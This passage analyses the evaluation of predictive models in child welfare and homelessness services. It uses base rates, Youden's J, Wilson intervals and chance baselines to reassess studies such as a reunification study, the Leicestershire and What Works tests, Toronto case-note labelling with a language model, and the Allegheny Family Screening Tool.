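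The difference comes mostly from how often each forest predicts "not reunified". The AAPI forest predicted it for 2 of 44 families (5%), and the topic forest for 21 of 84 (25%). A model that predicts it more often will identify more of the families that stay apart, even if it picks them at random, but it will also be wrong about more of the families that reunify. The topic forest wrongly predicted "not reunified" for 23% of the reunified families, and the AAPI forest for only 3%. J, which accounts for both kinds of error, is almost the same for the two forests, at 0.13 and 0.14.

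Random relabelling is enough to reproduce the topic forest's apparent advantage over the AAPI forest. Suppose the AAPI forest's two "not reunified" predictions are kept and nine of its other 42 predictions, chosen at random, are changed to "not reunified". The forest would then predict "not reunified" for a quarter of families, as the topic forest does. On average, it would correctly identify 35% of the families that stayed apart and wrongly predict "not reunified" for 23% of those that reunified. The topic forest's figures are 36% and 23%.

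The SVM trained on topics has the second-highest specificity of the 14, at 28.6%, but it also predicted "not reunified" for 28.6% of the reunified families. Its J is therefore exactly zero, which means its predictions had no relation to the outcome on this test set.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the two forests were trained and tested on different sets of families. The topic forest had 193 training families and the AAPI forest 101. A fairer comparison would train both on the same families and test both on the same 44. The study comes closest to this with the models that combine AAPI scores with topics, which used the 145 families with complete AAPI scores. Adding the topics did not help, and neither combined model identified any of the six families that stayed apart.

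### Which chance baseline to use

The researchers also compare specificity with two baselines. Their "constant predictor" is actually a coin flip, giving each answer half the time, and has a specificity of 50%. Their "random predictor" predicts "not reunified" 20% of the time and has a specificity of 20%. They conclude that the AAPI forest is worse than both baselines and that the topic forest is better than the random predictor but worse than the constant predictor.

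A "constant predictor" usually means one that predicts the same outcome for every case, so its specificity is either 0% or 100%. A reader who sees a constant predictor with a specificity of 50% may therefore misunderstand the comparison.

The larger problem is that specificity has no single chance level. In *The Dutch Draw*, a method for calculating baselines, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) consider predictors that label a random share θ of cases positive, which gives them a specificity of 1 − θ on average. A model's specificity should therefore be compared with the share of all cases that it labels negative.

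| Predictor | Share predicted "not reunified" (chance specificity) | Actual specificity | Share of reunified families misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAPI forest | 5% | 17% | 3% |
| NCFAS forest | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| Topic forest | 25% | 36% | 23% |
| Topic SVM | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80/20 guess | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The AAPI forest is 12 percentage points above its own chance level, and the topic forest is 11 points above its own. The claim that the AAPI forest is worse than a coin flip is true only of its specificity. On its test set, a coin flip would on average correctly identify three of the six families that stayed apart, but it would misjudge 19 of the 38 others, while the forest misjudged one of those 38.

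Either forest could have done this well by luck. Two families picked at random from the 44 AAPI families would have a 26% chance of including at least one of the six that stayed apart. For 21 families picked at random from the 84 topic families, the chance of including at least five of the 14 that stayed apart is about 24%.

Van de Bijl and colleagues go further and use the highest expected score among their random predictors as the baseline for each measure. For accuracy, this is the share of the more common outcome. None of the 14 reunification models exceeds it, and six equal it. On F1, none scores higher than always answering "reunified", although the AAPI forest comes close, with 0.925 against 0.927. For specificity, the best random predictor labels everyone negative and scores 100%, which no model can beat. Van de Bijl and colleagues regard a perfect baseline score, which also occurs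 for the true positive rate, as a sign that the measure is not a reliable guide to overall performance.

Accuracy and F1 are somewhat unfair measures here, because balanced training is meant to find more cases of the rarer outcome even though this lowers accuracy somewhat. J is a fairer measure, and its highest value among the 14 models is only 0.14.

### How much six families can show

One more or one fewer correct prediction would change the AAPI forest's results greatly. If it had missed the one family it identified, its specificity would be 0 and its J slightly negative. If it had identified one more, its specificity would be 33% and its J 0.31, well above the topic forest's.

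A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of cases. For 1 of 6 it gives −13% to 46%, which can't be right because a rate can't be negative. The approximation estimates the margin of error from the observed rate, and a rate based on six cases is a poor guide.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It asks of every possible true rate p whether the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error calculated from p itself. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives

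(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 1 of 6, p̂ is 0.167 and z²/n is 0.64. The centre of the interval is 0.297 and the margin is 0.267, so the interval runs from 3% to 56%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| AAPI SVM found 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% to 39% |
| AAPI forest found 1 of 6 | 17% | 3% to 56% |
| NCFAS forest found 1 of 11 | 9% | 2% to 38% |
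| Topic forest found 5 of 14 | 36% | 16% to 61% |
| AAPI forest misjudged 1 of 38 | 3% | 0.5% to 13% |
| Topic forest misjudged 16 of 70 | 23% | 15% to 34% |

The intervals for the two highlighted forests overlap almost entirely. The forests' specificities differ by 19 points, but a common way of combining two Wilson intervals gives a range for that difference from 25 points in favour of the AAPI forest to 48 points in favour of the topic forest. The same method gives a J between −0.03 and 0.54 for the AAPI forest and between −0.09 and 0.40 for the topic forest, so either could be anywhere from useless to moderately informative.

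The first row shows that a specificity of exactly zero can be misleading. The paper reports a false positive rate of 1 for the AAPI SVM, but that rate is based on only six families. The result is still compatible with a model that correctly identifies up to 39% of such families.

These intervals account only for the chance involved in which families ended up in the test set. A different split, or different random numbers in SMOTE, would also have produced a different model, so the true uncertainty is larger.

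A study this small could easily miss a useful signal. If the AAPI forest could identify half of the families that stay apart, it would find at most one in a random sample of six such families about 11% of the time. The evidence against the NCFAS forest is stronger, because a model with a true specificity of 40% would find at most one of 11 only 3% of the time. Combining the models' results would not help much, because the 133 families with both sets of scores also belong to the two larger groups, and some of them may appear in more than one test set.

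Cross-validation, with SMOTE applied only to the training folds, would have made better use of the data by testing on all 277 families. These would have included about 46 families that stayed apart, if such families were as common overall as in the test set. The interval around a specificity of 36% would still have been wide, but about 27 points instead of 45.

### Why the researchers left out AUC

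The paper compares the 14 models at a single threshold and gives no AUC. Moon and colleagues explain that AUC doesn't show which kinds of error a model makes at each threshold. AUC also covers thresholds that no agency would use. They add that choosing a threshold based on AUC ignores the value judgment about how serious each kind of error is.

They draw partly on *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), which examines risk assessment in criminal justice, child welfare and education. In one of its examples, two classifiers rank the same ten cases, half of them positive. The first has an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 60%, while the second has an AUC of 0.64 and an accuracy of 80%. An agency that chose by AUC would pick the model that makes twice as many mistakes at the threshold in use. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also warn that AUC varies a lot from sample to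 sample when there are few cases or one class is rare.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, adds that AUC doesn't change with the base rate, but the share of "high-risk" flags that are correct does. With an AUC of 0.70, roughly 70% of flags are correct when half of all cases are positive, but only about 10% are correct when 3% of cases are positive.

Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) reply in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* that most of these objections apply to any measure used alone. They regard accuracy as a worse alternative because it depends heavily on the class mix and counts both kinds of error equally. When only some thresholds matter, they suggest calculating the area under the part of the curve those thresholds cover. Their claim that accuracy has no closed-form confidence interval is less convincing, because accuracy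 on a fixed test set is a proportion and the Wilson formula applies. For the AAPI forest's 38 correct predictions out of 44, the formula gives an interval of 73% to 94%.

The researchers were right not to rely on AUC, and the two error rates they reported show that the accuracy of 86.4% was uninformative. However, using a threshold of 0.5 still involves a value judgment about how bad each kind of error is. For a random forest that fits the balanced training data well, that threshold treats wrongly predicting reunification as about five times as bad as wrongly predicting that a family will stay apart, because reunified families outnumber the others by about five to one. Some agencies might want that ratio and others might not, but the paper does not discuss it.

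An AUC, or preferably the scores themselves, would also have shown whether the models that predicted the same outcome for every family still ranked the families usefully. Such a model may have learned nothing or may just have its threshold in the wrong place, as the section on balanced training explained, and the published rates don't show which.

Even so, AUC would have been weak evidence with so few families, because a moderately good value could have arisen by chance. On a test set with 38 in one class and 6 in the other, a score with no information about the outcome has an AUC between about 0.25 and 0.75 in 95% of samples. For the topic models, with 70 and 14, the range is about 0.33 to 0.67.

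### Evidence from other studies of reunification

Other research strongly suggests that the risk scores have some predictive value. Fernandez and Lee, in *Accomplishing family reunification for children in care*, studied 145 children from 84 Australian families. Practitioners had rated the families on a version of the NCFAS designed for reunification cases. Each additional point in the overall score at the end of the case multiplied the odds of reunification by 8.39. For a child with an even chance of going home, a score one point higher would mean an 89% chance.

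*Development, Intent, and Use of the North Carolina Family Assessment Scales* (Kirk, 2012) summarises research on a larger group of 1,279 families in North Carolina whose children were close to being removed. When caseworkers rated a family as adequate or better at the end of services, the child was more likely to be living at home, both then and a year later. Kirk is the scale's principal developer and one of the researchers in that study, and so has an interest in the result.

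Part of this association is probably circular. The Australian practitioners used the scale when deciding about reunification, and Kirk says that closing ratings reflect the reasons for a caseworker's recommendation. A caseworker who has decided that a child should go home is likely to rate the family well, so the ratings can result from the decision they appear to predict. The link with where the child was living a year later is better evidence because that outcome came after the rating.

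The Midwestern study's models also had discharge scores, so if circularity raised the scores' apparent value elsewhere, it should have done so there too. Moon and colleagues suggest that it didn't because the parents want their children back and the team exists to reunite them, so both may give favourable ratings whatever the outcome. If nearly every family gets good scores at discharge, the scores can't separate those that are reunified from those that aren't. Kirk thinks inflated ratings are not a serious problem, because caseworkers have to defend their ratings to a supervisor.

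The disagreement could also come from the methods. Fernandez and Lee used one overall score in a logistic regression, which needs little data. The Midwestern models had to learn from many separate yes-or-no columns, with at most a few dozen families that stayed apart. Running the simpler regression on the agency's records would be a good first test of whether its scores are uninformative. Looking at the two groups' average discharge scores would be even easier and would show whether nearly everyone was rated favourably.

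A factor can be truly associated with reunification and still predict it poorly. *Going Home*, a study of Dutch child protection cases, found that the rate of reunification was 42% lower when parents had limited parenting capacities, after allowing for other factors. If a family without this difficulty has an 85% chance of reunification by the end of a program, a 42% lower rate would give a family with it about a 67% chance. A well-fitted model trained on balanced data from a caseload like the Midwestern one would label the family with the difficulty "not reunified", because its chance is below average. About two out of three such labels would be wrong. The topic forest did a little worse, with 16 of its 21 "not reunified" predictions wrong.

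### The researchers' wider argument

Moon and colleagues use the models mainly to question whether agencies should make such predictions at all. They argue that risk questionnaires reduce a complicated and changing family situation to a few fixed categories. The questionnaires also focus on what is wrong with the parents and leave out problems in the system, such as the shortage of good foster homes. The scores also depend on who gives them, since caseworkers with different experience or stress levels may rate the same family very differently.

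Much of this argument rests on interviews and fieldwork by other researchers, so it does not depend on whether a random forest identified one family or two. Kirk partly agrees about how the scores should be used. The NCFAS is meant to help caseworkers plan services, and its ratings should "inform, but not determine" decisions such as removing a child. A tool can help caseworkers choose between a parenting class and help with housing even if it can't predict which families will be reunified.

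The study's statistics add less to the argument than the researchers suggest. They write that they found quantitative support for the view that risk assessments are "largely irrelevant" to how cases end. The poor performance of these 14 models is a good reason not to use them, but it does not show that the scores themselves are irrelevant. Showing that would require a study able to detect a moderate signal, and six, seven or 11 families are too few. The results are even weaker evidence about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model used in Pennsylvania that the researchers also criticise, because it predicts a different outcome from different records.

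Moon and colleagues are more cautious about case notes. The notes are one person's account of events that a parent or child might describe differently. Caseworkers choose what to include, and during a criminal investigation they leave out some details for legal reasons. One caseworker described how the children felt on the way to a visit, while another recorded only the travel arrangements. Moon and colleagues therefore recommend against using notes to predict the outcomes of individual cases. They would rather analyse them in bulk to learn how caseworkers spend their time and what families need.

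They also worry that agencies will use the notes for prediction anyway. Companies already sell software that analyses case notes to help caseworkers manage their cases, and agencies have turned questionnaires designed for planning services into inputs for risk models. The topic forest's results give agencies little reason to do the same with their notes, since it correctly identified five families that stayed apart but wrongly predicted that 16 others would.

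## Retrospective tests on records of other social-service decisions

Researchers have run similar tests on thousands of records from English councils. Luck affects these results much less than those of the reunification study, but readers still need the base rates to interpret them. In one study, the model with the highest precision was only slightly better than chance. In another, the models missed four in five children at risk, yet at a base rate of 5% they would have been about 94.5% accurate.

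### Early Help in Leicestershire

Early Help is support that English councils offer to families whose difficulties are not serious enough for child protection. *Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning* (Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues, 2023) used 14,360 records of young people whom Leicestershire County Council assessed for Early Help between 2019 and 2022. The council gave Early Help support to 33.1% of them. It referred 56.6% to less intensive support, such as holiday activities ("some action"), and decided that 10.3% needed nothing more ("no action"). The records mostly concerned schooling, such as absences, exclusions and free school meals.

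The researchers trained a separate model for each decision and tested it on 4,308 records with their natural mix of outcomes. They reported recall and precision for each model. The false positive rate (FPR) at the same threshold follows from rearranging the precision formula:

FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision

The final support model flagged 82.7% of the young people who received support (its true positive rate), with a precision of 37.8%. At a base rate of 33.1%, it also flagged about 67% of those who did not receive support (its false positive rate, calculated as 0.827 × 0.331/0.669 × 0.622/0.378).

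The rates are this high because the researchers lowered the threshold. At the default of 0.5, a gradient-boosting model flagged 11% of the young people who received support, and at 0.27 it flagged 81%. The first two rows of this table are averages from cross-validation on the training records, and the other rows follow from those averages and the base rate.

| Gradient-boosting model for support | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.27 |
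|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 11% | 81% |
| Precision | 53% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 65% |
| Share of all young people flagged | 7% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 67% | 51% |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Youden's J | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Most of the rise in the true positive rate came from flagging ten times as many people. J also rose, from 0.06 to 0.17, so the lower threshold made better use of the scores. F1 makes the improvement look much larger than it was, because flagging everyone would have given an F1 of 0.50.

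If the model's probabilities were accurate, using a threshold of 0.27 would mean treating a missed young person as about 2.7 times as bad as a needless flag. The researchers say misses are often the worse error, but they chose the threshold for its balance of precision and recall, without estimating how bad either error is.

The final support model, a logistic regression, flagged about 3,100 of the 4,308 young people in the test set. About 1,180 of those flagged had received support. Flagging the same number at random would have found about 1,030, so the model found roughly 150 more.

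### Which Leicestershire model was best?

Lima Neto and colleagues suggest that class imbalance helps explain the low precision of their "support" (38%) and "no action" (12%) models. They point out that their "some action" model, trained on nearly balanced data, had a precision of 61%. But precision depends on how common the outcome is. Because 56.6% of the young people received "some action", flagging everyone would have given a precision of 56.6%.

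This table compares the three models with chance. The rows below precision are calculated from the first three rows, assuming the test set had the same mix of decisions as the full dataset.

| | Support | Some action | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 33.1% | 56.6% | 10.3% |
| True positive rate | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| Precision | 38% | 61% | 12% |
| Precision divided by base rate | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
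| False positive rate | 67% | 66% | 54% |
| Youden's J | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Precision on a balanced test set | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Accuracy | 49% | 60% | 48% |
| Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | 67% | 57% | 90% |

Relative to its base rate, the "some action" model improved precision the least, by 8% compared with 14% for the other two. This comparison is slightly biased against that model, because precision can't exceed 100%, which leaves less room for improvement when the outcome is common. J doesn't have this problem, and is highest for the support model and lowest for the "no action" model. On a balanced test set, all three would have a precision of about 55%, so the large differences in precision in the paper come almost entirely from the base rates.

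Balancing the training data would probably not have helped. As an earlier section showed, balancing has about the same effect as lowering the threshold to the base rate, which is 0.33 for support, and the researchers had already used a threshold below that.

The paper also gives the precision of the "some action" model as 31% in two places and 61% in others. The lower figure is impossible, because a model that correctly flags 79% of a group making up 56.6% of cases would have a precision of 51% even if it wrongly flagged all the remaining cases.

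### False negative rates by age

Lima Neto and colleagues also compared false negative rates between groups. The "some action" model missed 38% of the relevant children under seven and a half, 21% of those between that age and twelve and a half, and 3% of older children. The model may be very good at recognising which older children need "some action", or it may predict "some action" for nearly all of them. The false positive rate for each age group would show which, but the researchers compared the groups only on false negatives.

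They then used an algorithm that retrains the model to bring the false negative rates closer together. Recall rose from 80% to 85% and precision fell from 61% to 59%, which they considered an improvement in recall with a small loss of precision. But these figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 67% to 77% and J fell from 0.13 to 0.08. The model had moved closer to giving everyone the same answer, which would make the false negative rates equal.

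The researchers think such a model could eventually help find young people who need support but have not been referred. The council's records included 23,420 young people whom nobody had referred for an assessment. If 5% of them needed support and the support model's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 15,900 of them, of whom about 6% would need support. The error rates would probably change, though, because the model was trained only on people someone had already been worried about. The researchers say that such use would need careful thought and that AI should not drive referrals at this stage.

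### The What Works study and average precision

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, published a broader test in September 2020, summarised in *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021). Four English local authorities each chose two outcomes to predict. Most were about whether a case would escalate, for example whether a child would go on a protection plan or into care within a year of an assessment. One of the eight outcomes occurred in up to 17% of cases, and the other seven in 2% to 7%.

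The researchers decided beforehand that a model would succeed if its average precision exceeded 0.65. To calculate average precision, sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest and go down the list. At each true positive, note the share of cases so far that are positive, then average these shares:

average precision = (1/P) × Σ (precision at each positive case)

where P is the number of positive cases. If a list of ten cases has two positives, in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. This is a common way of estimating PR-AUC, so a random ranking scores about the base rate.

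No model met the standard. Clayton and colleagues give the number of models as 24, but Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* says the researchers built four versions for each of the eight outcomes, which would make 32. Neither account explains the difference, but 24 is the better figure to quote because it is stated outright.

A threshold of 0.65 is high for outcomes this rare. For the seven rarer ones, it is between 9 and 33 times what a random ranking would score. The models fell short of this standard, which the researchers described as lower than the one they would want for actual use, but the models may still have done better than guessing.

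Community Care reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk and six out of ten of their flags were wrong, so their recall was about 20% and their precision about 40%. These averages cover outcomes with different base rates, so the next table shows what the same recall and precision would mean at three of those rates.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 17% |
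|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.6% | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 94.5% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 98% | 95% | 83% |
| Youden's J | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Precision on a balanced test set | 97% | 93% | 77% |

With a base rate of 5%, 500 of 10,000 children would be at risk. The model would flag 250 children, of whom 100 would be at risk, and miss the other 400 at-risk children. Flagging 250 at random would find about 12 or 13. The model therefore finds eight times as many at-risk children as random flagging would, but it is less accurate overall than flagging nobody. On a balanced test set, its precision would rise from 40% to 93%, and a reader who saw only that figure would think it excellent.

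The Leicestershire support model has a similar precision (38%) and J to the What Works models, but it flags most people and misses few who received support, whereas the What Works models flag few people and miss most of those at risk. Clayton and colleagues worried that a model like this could discourage social workers from following up valid concerns.

Ten of the 24 models had an AUC above 0.65, which the researchers called an "easy win" because the models correctly identified most of the children who were not at risk. That explanation fits accuracy better than AUC, since a model that labels every child "not at risk" can be very accurate when few children are at risk, but its AUC is only 0.5. The researchers were still right to be wary of these results, because when an outcome is rare, most of a model's flags can be wrong even if its AUC is moderately good.

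### How other people reported the results

Several accounts of the study confused one measure with another. Rights for Children's campaign page *Bad decisions* reports that the best model "wrongly flagged 3 out of 5 children not considered in need of help", which would be a false positive rate of 60%. But the figure in Community Care's report was the share of flags that were wrong, averaged over the models. In the example of 10,000 children, a 60% false positive rate would mean 5,700 wrongly flagged children instead of 150.

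The University of Oxford's workshop summary *Automating analysis* describes the standard as "65% accuracy". A model that flagged nobody would have met that standard on every one of these outcomes, with accuracy between 83% and 98%.

Wajid Shafiq runs Xantura, a company that sells predictive tools to councils. His reply, *Data sharing, supported by machine learning, can deliver better outcomes*, describes the standard as getting the prediction right more than 65% of the time or identifying more than 65% of cases. Average precision doesn't measure that either. Shafiq says that one of Xantura's algorithms predicts "accurately more than 80% of the time" which child protection cases will lead to a child entering care in the next six to 12 months, and that it identifies 77% of the cases.

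Those figures could describe a very good model or a fairly ordinary one. If 80% is the precision, four in five flags are right and the model is far better than any What Works produced. If 80% is the accuracy, the precision depends on the base rate, which Shafiq does not give. It would be 17% if 5% of the children entered care and 50% if 20% did, though at that higher base rate, flagging nobody would also be 80% accurate.

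Shafiq mainly argues that What Works used only data from children's social care, while Xantura also uses sources such as school attendance, exclusions and youth offending. These extra records could plausibly help by revealing problems that social workers have not yet seen. The Leicestershire results are mild evidence against this, because those models had detailed attendance and exclusion data and their AUCs were only 0.56 to 0.63. But those models predicted a different decision and lacked social care histories, so they don't test the effect of combining both kinds of data. Xantura could settle much of the argument by publishing its counts of true and false positives and negatives.

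A report by Somerset council, quoted in Community Care, gave a "success rate of 95%" for an algorithm meant to identify potential recurring cases. If 5% of cases recur, an algorithm that flags no cases would have the same success rate.

### From text features to language models

What Works also found that using the text of social workers' reports improved its predictions for some outcomes and worsened them for others. Michael Sanders, a co-author, told Community Care that this was a surprise, because an earlier project in a single borough had found a large benefit. He thought the wording of reports might vary too much as staff, systems and ways of working change.

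The researchers did this work before large language models became common. These models can use the context of words in a note, whereas many older methods mainly count words. Agencies usually run large language models on their own computers because the notes are too sensitive to send to an outside company.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the reunification study, tested a small language model at a child welfare agency in Toronto. The agency writes each family a service plan with activities such as attending counselling, and it hoped to understand why some cases stayed open so long. The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, read each case note and judged, yes or no, whether it showed the family working on a given activity.

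The test covered 6,031 notes on 100 families, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths. Moon labelled all the notes by hand, consulting two colleagues at the agency about the ambiguous ones. The positive class is "relevant to the plan".

The paper gives the model's accuracy, measured as agreement with the hand labels, and both error rates for each length of case. The share of relevant notes can be calculated from these figures with the earlier formula for a test set's base rate.

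| Length of case | Notes | Relevant | Accuracy | Always giving the commoner answer | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 530 | 53% | 80% | 53% | 26.5% | 13.5% | 0.60 |
| 146–232 days | 925 | 56% | 78% | 56% | 32.4% | 13.5% | 0.54 |
| 233–387 days | 1,485 | 61% | 73% | 61% | 47.0% | 14.6% | 0.38 |
| 388–840 days | 3,095 | 45% | 73% | 55% | 38.2% | 13.4% | 0.48 |

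The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what two people would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of saying yes. Kappas calculated from the shares of relevant notes in the table match all four published values to within rounding, so the shares are probably right. About 51% of the notes were relevant, so the test set was nearly balanced even though nobody had balanced it. Accuracy is therefore much more informative here than in the English studies.

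The model did far better than a one-outcome predictor, and its J is well above that of any model in the Leicestershire or reunification studies. But the Toronto model had an easier task, because it only had to recognise something already written in the note. Its higher J therefore doesn't show that language models are better at predicting what will happen to families.

The model gave too many false positives, partly because some activities use broad phrases such as "enhancing their support system", and it counted almost anything about support as a match. The researchers had also removed names, so if a plan required the father to do something, a note about anyone doing it could count. The false negatives often involved abbreviations for hospitals or terms that local social workers would know.

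The agency would probably care most about notes that are no longer about the plan, since they may signal new problems. If "not relevant" is the positive class, the model's recall is 73.5% for the shortest cases but only 53% for those lasting 233 to 387 days, so it would miss nearly half of these notes in that group. Moon and colleagues conclude that such a tool could help caseworkers see how a case is going but should not decide whether a family is making progress. Even the agency's staff could disagree about that. In one case, the plan was to find two parents a mediator, but a caseworker reluctantly took on the role, and it was unclear whether this counted.

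More than half the notes came from just 25 families, and notes about the same family tend to raise the same difficulties. The published confidence intervals for kappa are about as wide as they would be if all the notes were independent, so they understate the uncertainty. The researchers also tried several prompts and kept the one that gave the most accurate and relevant answers. If they chose it using the same notes they used to measure the error rates, the published rates are slightly too low.

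### From labels to family risk scores

In a later paper, *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) study what happens when agencies use rankings to ration scarce services. They ran the same language model on 37,201 notes about 583 families and scored each family's risk as the share of its notes that the model labelled as not aligned with the plan. The average score was 0.443 for families served by teams in inner Toronto and 0.385 for those in outer Toronto, a gap of 0.058.

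They cite the earlier test as validation, but its error rates suggest that a family's risk score may depend on the length of its case. The share of notes a model labels relevant is FPR + J × the true share, where J is the true positive rate minus the FPR, and the risk score is 1 minus the labelled share. If half of a family's notes are relevant, its score should be 0.50. With the error rates for the shortest cases, its expected score is 1 − (0.265 + 0.60 × 0.5), or about 0.44. With those for cases of 233 to 387 days, it is about 0.34. The scores of two families with the same share of relevant notes could therefore differ by about 0.10 because the model makes more mistakes on cases of one length than the other.

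That is larger than the gap between the two parts of the city. It could explain some of the gap if inner and outer Toronto have different mixes of short and long cases, though the mixes would have to be very different to explain all of it. The errors could also hide part of a real difference. With a J of about 0.48 across all the notes, a true gap of 0.12 would appear as about 0.058. Comparing the two areas within each band of case length would help show which is happening.

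The prompt also changed slightly. In the first study, it covered progress toward "completing or working on" an activity, and in the later one, only progress toward "completing" it. This may make little difference, but the model's output could be yes less often, so the measured error rates may not carry over exactly.

### Language models and homelessness

Some homelessness services must choose who gets scarce housing. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can rank the households in need. It gave several models the questionnaire answers of real households in St. Louis, two households at a time, asked which should get the longer-term housing, and combined the choices into a full ranking. The rankings changed considerably from run to run, differed between models and did not match the scoring systems that the city's services use. They were also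 worse than those scores at predicting caseworkers' decisions, which the scores themselves did not predict very well.

In this design, the model must choose one household from each pair, so it can't give every household the same answer. The design has no balanced or natural test set in the usual sense. A ranking has a false positive rate only after someone decides how many households will get housing.

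*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a test that is closer to the reunification study. Language models predict which of four levels of housing each of 471 street-outreach clients will reach, with or without a summary of their case notes. The summaries cover only notes from before the prediction period, which makes the test stricter than one that uses scores from the end of a case. In a random forest analysis, the most useful predictor was the highest level of housing a client had reached before 2019. Predicting that level again would therefore be a good baseline, in addition to predicting the most common level for every client.

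*Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (2026), which compares language models with older methods on health records, handles class balance most clearly. The researchers balanced only the training data, by dropping some of the veterans who had not become homeless. The validation and test sets kept the real base rate, and no patient appeared in more than one set. The researchers calculated sensitivity, specificity and precision for risk groups of several sizes, so an agency could look up the results for the number of people it can help.

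They matched the two classes on gender, age group and race instead of dropping veterans at random. If men were 90% of those who became homeless, men would also be 90% of the comparison group, and the model could not learn from the training data that men were at higher or lower risk. The formula for undoing random balancing can't restore this information. The researchers also reported the ratio of observed to expected cases, which can reveal the resulting errors in the probabilities. If 1% of veterans became homeless and a model gave them an average risk of 20%, the ratio would be 0.05, and users would know not to read the scores as real risks.

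## Tools in use, and why a recorded decision is an imperfect measure of error

The social-service studies described so far ran models on old records, so the predictions could not affect anyone. When an agency uses a tool every day, cases arrive in their natural proportions, and the agency can measure the base rate. The number of flags that staff can follow up often determines the threshold. The flags also lead to investigations and services, which change the outcomes that researchers later use to check the predictions.

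### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone phones to report a concern about a child, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). The county's human services department says the tool covers reports that state law allows the county to dismiss (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

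The tool's developers, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), explain in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* that it predicts removal, assuming the county investigates. The screener sees a score from 1 to 20, and each point covers 5% of cases. The score draws on records of earlier referrals, welfare, jail, juvenile probation and mental health treatment. It doesn't use the allegation itself, so it can fail to reflect an emergency that the caller has just described.

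At first, the tool marked the riskiest 15% of calls as "mandatory screen-ins", which only a supervisor could screen out. In a redesign that began in 2017, the team decided to raise that share to 25%. They used 14,417 test records to publish error rates at the new threshold for a copy of the original model and several possible replacements. The last two columns here are calculated from those rates and a base rate of 13%, the share of investigated children who went into care within two years.

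| Model | True positive rate | False positive rate | Youden's J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original (logistic regression) | 54% | 20% | 0.34 | 29% |
| Support vector machine | 57% | 20% | 0.37 | 30% |
| Random forest | 58% | 20% | 0.38 | 30% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 61% | 19% | 0.42 | 32% |

The support vector machine had a radial kernel, like the ones in the reunification study that predicted the same outcome for every family. This one worked, probably because it was trained on 32,086 records instead of a few hundred at most, and because the team set the kernel's width according to the number of features.

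A false positive rate of 20% is easier to judge once the share of children flagged is fixed. If 25% of children are flagged and only 13% go into care, even a perfect ranking must flag 12 of every 87 children who stay at home, giving a false positive rate of 14% and a precision of 52%. Flagging at random would give a false positive rate of 25% and a precision of 13%. The copy of the original is roughly midway between the two on both measures. Its accuracy is about 77%, compared with 87% for flagging nobody.

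The team had earlier published better results, but they were wrong. The team had divided the records at random, so one child's record could be in the training set and a sibling's, from the same call, in the test set. Siblings usually have the same outcome, so this leaked information much as applying SMOTE before a split does. The team had also chosen the model's 71 features using all the data, including the test records. They say that finding these mistakes sooner would not have affected the decision to use the tool.

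The tool's error rates also differ from the county's. Among the first 11,157 referrals after the launch, supervisors overrode nearly one in four mandatory screen-ins. Staff investigated more than a quarter of calls at every score. Their decisions followed the screener's rating of risk and safety much more closely than they followed the score. Decisions followed the score more closely after a second version of the tool came into use in December 2018.

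### What evaluators and critics found

The county commissioned two Stanford researchers to evaluate the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a screen-out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. They found that with the tool, staff identified more children who needed further help, and the gap in case-opening rates between Black and White children narrowed.

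These measures of accuracy are reasonable but imperfect. Two months without another report may only mean that nobody phoned, and "further action" is a caseworker's decision. However, the county hides the scores from the workers who investigate, so a high score can't directly influence their findings. A second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), also looked at later referrals and removals, which depend on what callers and officials do.

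Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, report that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening, case openings and removals. Two of the three helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in the result. Smaller disparities don't show that decisions became more accurate, because staff could narrow a gap by making more mistakes about one group.

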